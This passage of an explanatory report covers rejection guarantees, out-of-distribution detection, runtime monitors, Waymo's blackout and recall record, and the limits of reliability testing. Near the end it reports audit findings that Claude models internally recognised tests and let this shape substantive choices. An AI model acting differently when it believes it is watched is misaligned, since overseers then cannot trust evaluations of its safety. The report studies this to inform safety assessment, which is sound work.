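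Asking at random on each step works here because an agent stuck at the wall stays in the level longer and has more chances to ask. The delay is harmless because going to the wall does no damage. If reaching the wrong goal killed the character, the request could come too late.

Language models can also quit a task. In another experiment, Plaut and his colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools, and told them to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not test an instruction that urged caution without offering the option to quit, so the improvement may have come partly from the reminder to be careful.

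Plaut and his colleagues proved that an agent that can ask a human mentor for help can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, and can transfer what it learned between similar situations. Suppose a spot on an X-ray becomes much more dangerous once it exceeds 3 mm. A measure based on size alone would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly identical, so the agent would not ask for help.

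### Rejecting inputs with a guarantee

A guarantee is possible without a measure of similarity. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study a classifier that may reject an input instead of answering. Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q the distribution of the inputs that arrive later, which can be anything at all. The classifier h gives answers on a set S of accepted inputs, and f(x) is the correct answer for input x. They bound two quantities:

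- The rejection rate on familiar inputs is the probability that x, drawn from P, lies outside S.
- The error rate on new inputs is the probability that x, drawn from Q, lies inside S and h(x) ≠ f(x).

A classifier could avoid all errors by rejecting every input. Limiting its rejection rate on familiar inputs rules this out, but nobody can set a similar limit for new inputs, because the classifier might be right to reject all of them.

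Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and a batch of new inputs without labels. It works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier c, of the same general type, that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a chosen share ε of the batch, reject all inputs on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

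Suppose a vaccine stays good between two unknown temperatures and spoils outside them. In tests, it stayed good when stored at 3 °C and 7 °C and spoiled at 0 °C and 10 °C. The classifier h predicts "good" from 3 °C to 7 °C. Ten new shipments arrive, stored at 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 15 and 20 °C.

A classifier c that predicts "good" from 1 °C to 9 °C fits the four tests equally well, but it disagrees with h about the shipments at 1, 2, 8 and 9 °C, which are 40% of the batch. With ε set at 10%, Rejectron rejects those four. Every range that fits the tests leads to the same predictions for the other six, so the algorithm stops, and none of those six predictions can be wrong.

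Rejectron accepts the shipments at 15 °C and 20 °C, even though no training example was that warm, because a single range that includes 7 °C and excludes 10 °C cannot include either temperature. If the vaccine could recover at higher temperatures, both this reasoning and the guarantee would fail.

The algorithm works in general for the same reason. The correct rule f is one of the candidates for c. If the accepted inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a share ε of the batch, step 2 would find f, or a candidate that disagreed with h even more, and the algorithm would continue. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so with enough examples it will rarely reject other inputs from P. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

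With n training examples and n new inputs, the rejection rate is at most ε* and the error rate at most 2ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. For a range on a line, d is 2. With δ at 1%, a million examples of each kind limit rejections to about 1.5% and errors to about 3.1%. With ten thousand, the limits are about 13% and 26%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some types of classifier, any method needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε², compared with roughly d/ε when the inputs do not change. Lowering the limit tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples.

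A version of the guarantee holds even if an attacker knows h and chooses every new input. In an experiment with handwritten letters, the attacker found one misclassified example of each letter and submitted thousands of almost identical copies. A standard method that judges each input separately had an error rate of 77% on this test, compared with 0.8% when the unusual inputs were capital letters. A learner that sees the whole batch can detect that suspiciously many inputs are nearly identical. This is practical for a website that reviews uploaded images every night, but not for a car approaching a junction, which cannot wait for a batch.

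The error rate is also a share of all new inputs, including the rejected ones. A rate of 2% could mean that the classifier accepted only 2% of new inputs and got all of them wrong. The right answers must not change between training and use, so the guarantee does not cover a new legal limit on a drug dose. The developer must also know a limited class of rules that contains the correct one or a close approximation. If the best rule in the class may be wrong on up to 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee that both rates stay below about 3.5%. For a large language model, nobody knows a suitable class that is small enough to make these limits useful.

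### When detection is possible

Finding the best classifier in step 2 can also take a great deal of computation. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid this for some types of classifier by accepting or rejecting the new distribution as a whole. Their method must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability. If it accepts, its classifier has a low error rate on the new distribution. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

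One algorithm by Klivans and colleagues compares averages, spreads, correlations and similar statistics, called moments, between the new inputs and the known training distribution. If the moments match closely enough, the algorithm fits a polynomial to the training examples and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. They prove that this works for several simple types of rule, such as small decision trees, when the training inputs follow certain standard distributions. The algorithm may still reject a harmless change, because it is required to accept only when the distributions are the same. For some other types of rule, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

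In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that no algorithm trained only on familiar examples can, in general, learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs whatever distribution they come from. One problem is that familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap. If the same X-ray image could come from either a familiar hospital or a new one, the best decision depends on how often each sends it, and the training data contain no information about the new hospital.

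Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a model may be unable to learn to tell them apart. A thousand familiar points on a line leave gaps between them, and an unfamiliar distribution could lie inside any gap. Fang and colleagues show that with fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but the theorem does not limit how many examples the learner would need.

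Extra assumptions can make detection possible again. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is enough. If that distance is 1 and a familiar example lies at 5, the detector can safely accept everything from 4 to 6. With enough examples, the accepted ranges cover nearly all familiar inputs. A limit on how sharply the probability density can change also works if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known maximum width, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

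| Work | What the learner sees | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs | The correct rule stays the same and belongs to a known, limited class | Few errors on new inputs and few rejections of familiar ones |
| Klivans and colleagues | The same | Simple rules and a standard training distribution | An efficient test that accepts or rejects the whole new distribution |
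| Fang and colleagues | Familiar examples only | None that restricts unfamiliar inputs enough | No general detector |
| Garov and Chaudhuri | Familiar examples only | A minimum distance, or smooth densities without overlap | Detection is learnable |

The positive and negative results are compatible because Rejectron does not have to decide whether an input is unfamiliar. It accepted the shipment at 20 °C because the answer was certain, although the temperature was new. A detector as Fang and colleagues define it would have to flag that shipment if it came from an unfamiliar distribution. An extended version of their work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), concludes that developers should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

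### How a runtime monitor decides

Most systems use a runtime monitor that scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. For a classifier, the simplest score is the probability it assigns to its most likely answer. Plaut and his colleagues tested this score on 15 language models with five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models tuned for chat, the probabilities did not match how often the answers were correct. For example, answers given with 90% probability were not correct 90% of the time. However, the probabilities still tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

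A monitor can use a model's probabilities to catch errors if wrong answers tend to get lower probabilities than correct ones, even when the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. If a model gave every correct answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, a threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly, even if the model was right only half the time. Real scores overlap, so the developer has to trade off missed errors against false alarms. Developers commonly score 1,000 familiar inputs and put the threshold just above the 50 lowest scores, so that the monitor rejects about 5% of similar inputs. This sets the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs, but it does not measure how many errors the monitor will catch.

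*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that all inputs the monitor accepts should lie within the declared conditions of use, and that the network's error rate on them should be below a stated limit. Developers can test both requirements on samples. The declared conditions also have to describe something the monitor can observe. If a car's designers restrict it to Munich, a monitor that receives only camera images is unlikely to distinguish Munich from other German cities. A satellite positioning receiver would do this much better.

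### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

The runway study by Dario and colleagues compares three kinds of monitor on the same network. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The monitors work as follows:

- The conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the declared landing cone, using data from other sensors.
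- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. It rejects an image if any of these values is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model monitor looks at numbers from the network's last layer before the output. During setup, it groups the numbers from correct detections and draws a box around each group. It rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside the boxes.

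Dario and colleagues report missed errors and false alarms as shares of all images. Dividing those shares by the numbers of images the network got wrong and right gives these rates for the ordinary test images:

| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Right results rejected | Failure rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
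| Model | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The image monitor was barely more likely to reject a wrong result than a right one. All three monitors together caught nearly half the errors, but they rejected about 41% of all images, and the failure rate on the remaining images fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The model monitor alone achieved most of that reduction while rejecting about 11% of images.

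The image monitor did much better at the task it was built for. When the researchers added the strongest visual noise, it rejected every image, while the model monitor caught only about 6% of the network's errors. But with the strongest fog, the network was still right on 71% of the images, and the image monitor rejected 94% of those. With a medium level of frosted blur, the network failed on 39% of the images, and the image monitor caught fewer than one in six of these failures because the four measured properties usually stayed within their normal ranges.

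A monitor can therefore be good at recognising images unlike the training data and bad at predicting errors. Developers should test it against the outcome they care about. If they want to prevent errors, they need labels showing which of the network's answers were wrong, not only which images were unfamiliar.

These monitors are simple, and better ones might separate right from wrong results more sharply, but Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors currently reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. A pilot whose landing aid rejects two out of five good images will often have to fall back on landing without it.

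### When many cars ask at once

A fallback that works for one system may fail when thousands use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, and their requests created a backlog. Some cars had to wait for answers, which added to the congestion.

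The cars coped fairly well at first, but Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the difficulties grew as the power cut continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The backlog also affected people trying to move the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes Waymo telling regulators that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

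Waymo acknowledges that simultaneous requests caused some of the delays, but how much of the disruption they caused is unclear. The company names the disabled traffic lights as the main cause of the gridlock, and weeks later it had not disclosed how many of its cars stalled.

Suppose a fleet of cars has 20 remote workers who can each answer 30 requests an hour, or 600 in total, and the cars usually send 300. During a power cut, they send 900. The queue grows by 300 requests an hour, so after two hours a car that asks for help has to wait an hour for a reply. The usual staffing is adequate as long as the cars have problems at different times, but a power cut gives them all the same problem at once.

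Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. But the cars' caution and the company's staffing are parts of one safety measure. The proof by Plaut and his colleagues assumes that a mentor is always available to answer. Their proof for agents without a mentor assumes that abstaining never does harm, which is false when a taxi stops in front of a fire engine. Some of the stopped taxis also blocked one another, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so workers may have needed to free them in a particular order.

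Waymo eventually used a different fallback, pausing the service, telling the cars to pull over and park, and bringing them back to its depots in groups. It has since changed the system so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut. Cars that come to dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Jain said, as quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

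This should help in the next power cut, because Waymo now has specific instructions for that situation. It will not help if something else confuses the whole fleet at once, such as earthquake damage, and Waymo will then still need enough remote workers. At a hearing in March 2026, Jain said that the company can increase remote assistance as demand rises, but city supervisors doubted that this would be enough in an emergency (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

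### Limiting what a system can do

Developers can also reduce the harm from surprising inputs without detecting them, by limiting an agent's permissions. If an agent has permission to read files but not to delete them, no input, however strange, can make it delete one, provided the permission system works. This worst-case guarantee about actions does not lower the failure rate, but it limits how serious some failures can be.

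A health service could apply the same principle by letting an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Whatever a patient typed or photographed, the system could not prescribe isotretinoin, an acne capsule that can cause severe birth defects.

A prescription from a restricted list can still be unsafe. If the system mistakes a skin cancer for acne, even a mild cream could do serious harm by delaying treatment. The harm depends on the patient's condition as well as the medicine, so the system still has to recognise cases it should not treat.

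The health service could therefore combine the list with human review. For example, a physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. Even if no serious errors occurred in those 500 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Physician approval can prevent harm only for the first 100 patients. After that, the restriction on medicines is the only safeguard that applies to every prescription before the patient receives it.

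## Do declared conditions cover what arrives? The record of driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis offer a rare chance to compare written conditions of use with what happened on the road. California requires the company to declare those conditions, called an operational design domain, before its cars carry the public. Federal law requires it to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued recalls over stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall meant changing their software or restricting where they could drive.

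### What Waymo declared

The California Public Utilities Commission describes the approval process in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The manufacturer writes the ODD and submits it to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues a permit if satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer needs new approval to extend the area. In 2022 Waymo's area covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a version that added more of Northern and Southern California. The commission, which regulates paid rides, approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for this larger area on 14 August 2026.

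Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* gives these conditions:

| Condition | What Waymo declares |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All times of day and night |
| Area | The parts of California marked on a map |

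Apart from areas outside the map, Waymo's statement firmly excludes only snow and ice. California's definition of an ODD allows "other domain constraints", but the statement doesn't mention floods, construction zones, school buses or police officers directing traffic. The natural reading is that the ODD includes all of these, because they occur on roads and in weather that Waymo declares without exception.

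Waymo also reserves the right to narrow its operations at any time, for example at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. The limits in force on a given evening may therefore be much tighter than the publicly declared conditions, and Waymo does not list them in the statement. The company says it designs its cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, if they meet anything outside the current limits. This helps only if the software can detect that the car is outside those limits.

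The statement applies only to California, and some of the failures happened elsewhere. It is still a useful standard for judging them because the recalls covered the same driving system nationwide.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account of the defect, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on too early.

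Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct school buses and other priority vehicles. That feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking a school bus or other priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path.

A school bus on a city street is an ordinary input, well inside the declared conditions, and the car had recognised it. The streets had not changed, so P(x) in Zhao's formula stayed roughly the same, but a software update changed F(x). Even a complete description of the conditions of use could not have prevented this. Waymo could have caught the fault only by testing the new release on a wide enough variety of stopped school buses to trigger it.

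In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the bus. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and its safety board decided on a formal recall on 2 December. The company reported no collisions.

The fix may not have worked. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the Austin school district about a car that drove past a stopped bus when a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had failed. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*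 (2026), the query covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Continued violations would not prove that the original fault remained. Waymo's report describes a narrow fault in which a car that is stopping or has stopped sets off again. In its earlier investigation, NHTSA asked about any car that passed a bus while the bus was preparing to load passengers, loading or unloading them, or finishing, or while its stop arm was out. Passing without ever slowing down would also be a violation, but it would need a different repair. The agency's list also shows some of the detail that a phrase like "city streets" leaves out.

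### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected potentially impassable water and drove on at reduced speed. The conditions declared in the California statement covered this situation, since they include every speed limit and all weather except widespread snow and ice.

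A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have helped here, because the car had already detected the danger. It needed a rule that made it stop. On a faster road, the software responded to a possible flood by slowing down, much as a sensible driver would for a puddle.

Waymo changed the region that same day to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this with weather-related controls and map changes in all 3,791 affected cars. NHTSA described this as an interim remedy in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and noted that the final remedy was still under development.

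The new limit is based on the weather and places that make floods likely, since nobody knows in advance exactly which roads will flood. The cars therefore have to avoid some roads that turn out to be dry, and a car could still meet a flood on a permitted road if a water main burst on a sunny day.

### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo explicitly lists freeways in its declared conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases from the spring of 2026 in which cars entered freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane.

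Waymo attributes the May cases to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard, or both. For example, if a lorry ahead brakes suddenly, the software might select the empty lane beyond the cones as the safest place to go. The first fault requires better perception and the second requires a different ranking of dangers, so cars will still enter construction zones if the developer fixes only one.

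After the Phoenix cases, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of planned closures and responded to them. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. From 16 June it installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. It also gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives a date about a month later.

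By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. The recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one incident, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this to 5 November, but *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026) places it in the following week, which would fit the three incidents on 9 November.

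On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across every lane, so that nobody can overtake and workers ahead can clear debris or a crash. No sign or cone marks the restriction, and many human drivers have never seen a traffic break. Hogan found the first one confusing but stayed behind the police car. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

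Waymo has not said publicly whether its software failed to recognise the closed lanes in the autumn or recognised them and gave them too little weight. It had no remedy ready when it filed the recall of 4,488 cars on 19 November. The company reported no collisions or injuries.

The DMV had already barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed those of 18 May. Before it lifts the ban, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and safely respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations "within their operational design domain". So the regulator also treats these situations as part of the declared region, although the ODD statement does not name them.

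At least 15 of the 24 incidents in these two recalls happened on three days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a badly placed row of cones that misleads one of them may mislead every other Waymo car that passes that night. Human drivers who enter a closed lane by mistake mostly do so one at a time, for unrelated reasons.

### Police hand signals

Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November, over how its cars behave at intersections where a person directs traffic. Citing NHTSA's notice, the Chinese news outlet 界面 (Jiemian) reports in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026) that a car might stop at an officer's signal but then fail to stay stopped. According to Claims Journal, the recall came after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

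This too happened inside the declared conditions, at an intersection. The car recognized the signal at first, but once it could no longer detect the officer, it failed to treat the last instruction as still in force. A test using thousands of photographs of officers with raised hands could have given excellent results without revealing this fault, because the failure depends on a sequence of events. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

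Hogan lists several other situations of this kind. The person waving the car through a red light may not be a police officer, or an officer's detour may lead onto a freeway where the car is not allowed. The second has become more likely since November, because the freeway ban took away a route the car could previously have followed.

In a letter, NHTSA described a wider pattern of driverless cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Most of these things are common enough for an engineer to list, but emergency workers combine and move them to suit each incident, and how a car should respond depends on what the workers are trying to do.

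### Changing the software or shrinking the region

Waymo and its regulators used two kinds of remedy. Software changes lower the failure rate on inputs the cars still receive, while restrictions on where or when the cars drive reduce how often those inputs arrive.

| Failure | Change to the region | Change to the software |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | None in the recall | Installed 5–17 November 2025 |
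| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Under development on 11 May 2026 |
| Construction zones | Freeway limits in April and from 19 May 2026 | Installed 16–29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | California ban from 11 November 2026, national pause announced by 17 November | Under development in November 2026 |
| Hand signals | None reported | Completed by 6 November 2026 |

Restrictions take effect much faster than software corrections. Waymo kept its cars away from likely floods on the day of the incident, but took eight weeks from the first known school-bus case to finish installing a correction. A restriction also works when nobody yet understands the fault, because a car kept off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone.

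This certainty depends on a category that contains the failures and that the car can recognize. Maps mark freeways, so Waymo can exclude them completely. It could not have excluded only freeways with confusing cones, because a car that could reliably identify those would not have had the problem. Waymo therefore stopped all freeway trips to prevent failures on a small fraction of them. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

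School buses are harder to exclude. Waymo could keep its cars off certain streets when buses run, but buses use much of the road network and run at times when parents and commuters want taxis. Hand signals would be harder still to exclude, since an officer may direct traffic at any intersection after a crash. Waymo had to fix its software in both cases.

Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere. A passenger whose Waymo can no longer use the freeway may take a longer trip on city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, or ride with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on most of the freeway network, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The DMV's decision is easier to defend as a temporary measure, because the cars kept entering places where people were working, even after a previous correction.

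### Safer on average and unsafe in one place

Waymo has a strong answer to this list of failures. Rivers reports that the company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and its published crash comparison covers about 270 million miles. The comparison uses crashes per million miles at each level of severity, set against an estimated rate for human drivers in similar places. It is most convincing for serious crashes, because people often don't report minor ones.

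Most of the analysis comes from Waymo. In a comparison of insurance claims published in 2024 and covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not rely on the company's own classification of crashes. However, Waymo staff helped researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re write the study, which predates the 2025 launch of the public freeway service.

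A large advantage of this kind is quite compatible with a serious hazard in one part of the region. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles everywhere. A driverless fleet has 1 per 100 million on 99.9% of its miles, but 200 per 100 million on the remaining 0.1%, which it drives through construction zones. Its overall rate is

(0.999 × 1) + (0.001 × 200) ≈ 1.2 per 100 million miles

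The fleet's average rate is 94% lower than the human rate, even though the fleet is ten times as dangerous as human drivers in construction zones. These rates are invented to illustrate how little a rare condition affects the average.

The problem might not show up in the crash record. In 270 million miles, this fleet would drive 270,000 miles through construction zones and would have about 0.5 serious crashes there on average, so it would more likely than not have none. The absence of collisions in Waymo's closed-lane incidents is therefore weak evidence that the cars are safe around road workers.

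Near misses can give an earlier warning than crashes if we know how many chances to fail there were. Waymo makes more than half a million trips a week. At that pace, the 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November would be roughly one per 260,000 trips. But most trips never come near a closed freeway lane, and Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly. If the cars encountered 100,000 closures in that period, they failed at about one in 9,000. If they encountered 1,000, they failed at about one in 90, which would be a serious risk to road crews.

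The average also combines risks to different people. A passenger who takes one trip a week benefits from the fleet's low overall crash rate, but a worker who spends every night in a construction zone is exposed mainly to the failure rate there. The DMV based its ban on the danger in those zones, where workers, vehicles and equipment were present, and could do so without disputing Waymo's overall comparison.

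Waymo can fairly reply that regulators should also compare its cars with human drivers in each part of the region, since people enter construction zones and pass school buses too. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the school-bus recall. A full comparison would need the human failure rate per closed lane or stopped bus, which is much harder to find than crash rates.

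### Written limits for roads and for text

Every failure in these recalls fits within the conditions that Waymo declared for California, and none happened because a car had strayed into snow or off the map. The failures depended on temporary signs, water on the road, and people controlling traffic, none of which the written conditions describe. Adding these to the document would have helped Waymo decide what to test, but would not by itself have corrected the software that set off again in front of a school bus.

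The declared conditions were still useful after the failures. California could bar the cars from freeways before anyone diagnosed the fault, because the company and the regulator already used "freeway" as a category. The snow exclusion may also have prevented failures, but a list of recalls cannot show this because it includes only the cases in which something went wrong.

Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) is unusually broad, so its record is weaker evidence about narrow ones. A shuttle that follows one route in daylight meets far fewer situations, and its engineers could study every junction on the route. A chatbot with a single job also meets fewer situations, and its limits are easier to enforce than those of a taxi in traffic because it can decline a request without blocking a fire engine.

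Driverless taxis are probably too easy a test case for judging general-purpose chatbots. A car can check its position against a map, but software that enforces a ban on a topic has to interpret text, and users can rephrase a request until it gets through. Nobody in these recalls appears to have been trying to make the cars fail. The failures also happened in public, where police officers issued citations and other drivers posted videos. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice in a private conversation, the only person who sees it may not know it is wrong.

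## Can testing reach inputs that are rare or chosen by an attacker?

Bystanders rarely see a chatbot give bad advice, so its developer has to find most failures by testing. Suppose the developer runs n independent tests and the model passes them all. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time solves

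(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After a large number n of tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. At that confidence level, a thousand tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but they cannot distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 inputs from one that never fails.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would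 rise to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's published crash comparison covers almost that distance, so a company can reach it once it carries the public, but the public is then exposed to any faults the testing has yet to find. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but a new release can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's did around school buses.

### A million years of testing

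Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

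Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One, which some engineers use, is to extrapolate from the way a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

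Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But programmers may make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, engineers who assumed independence would underestimate it by a factor of about 300, and a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures.

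According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims about reliability.

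Chatbot developers can run many tests in parallel, so the number of tests limits them more than the time does. Consider a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once in testing, the developer would need about 30 million conversations and a reliable way to grade them. OpenAI's deployment simulation was meant to detect new misbehaviour about 300 times more common than this.

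The arithmetic also holds only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use. In 43% of transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the audits overstate the model's safety or by how much, and running more of the same audits would not help.

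### Making rare answers common

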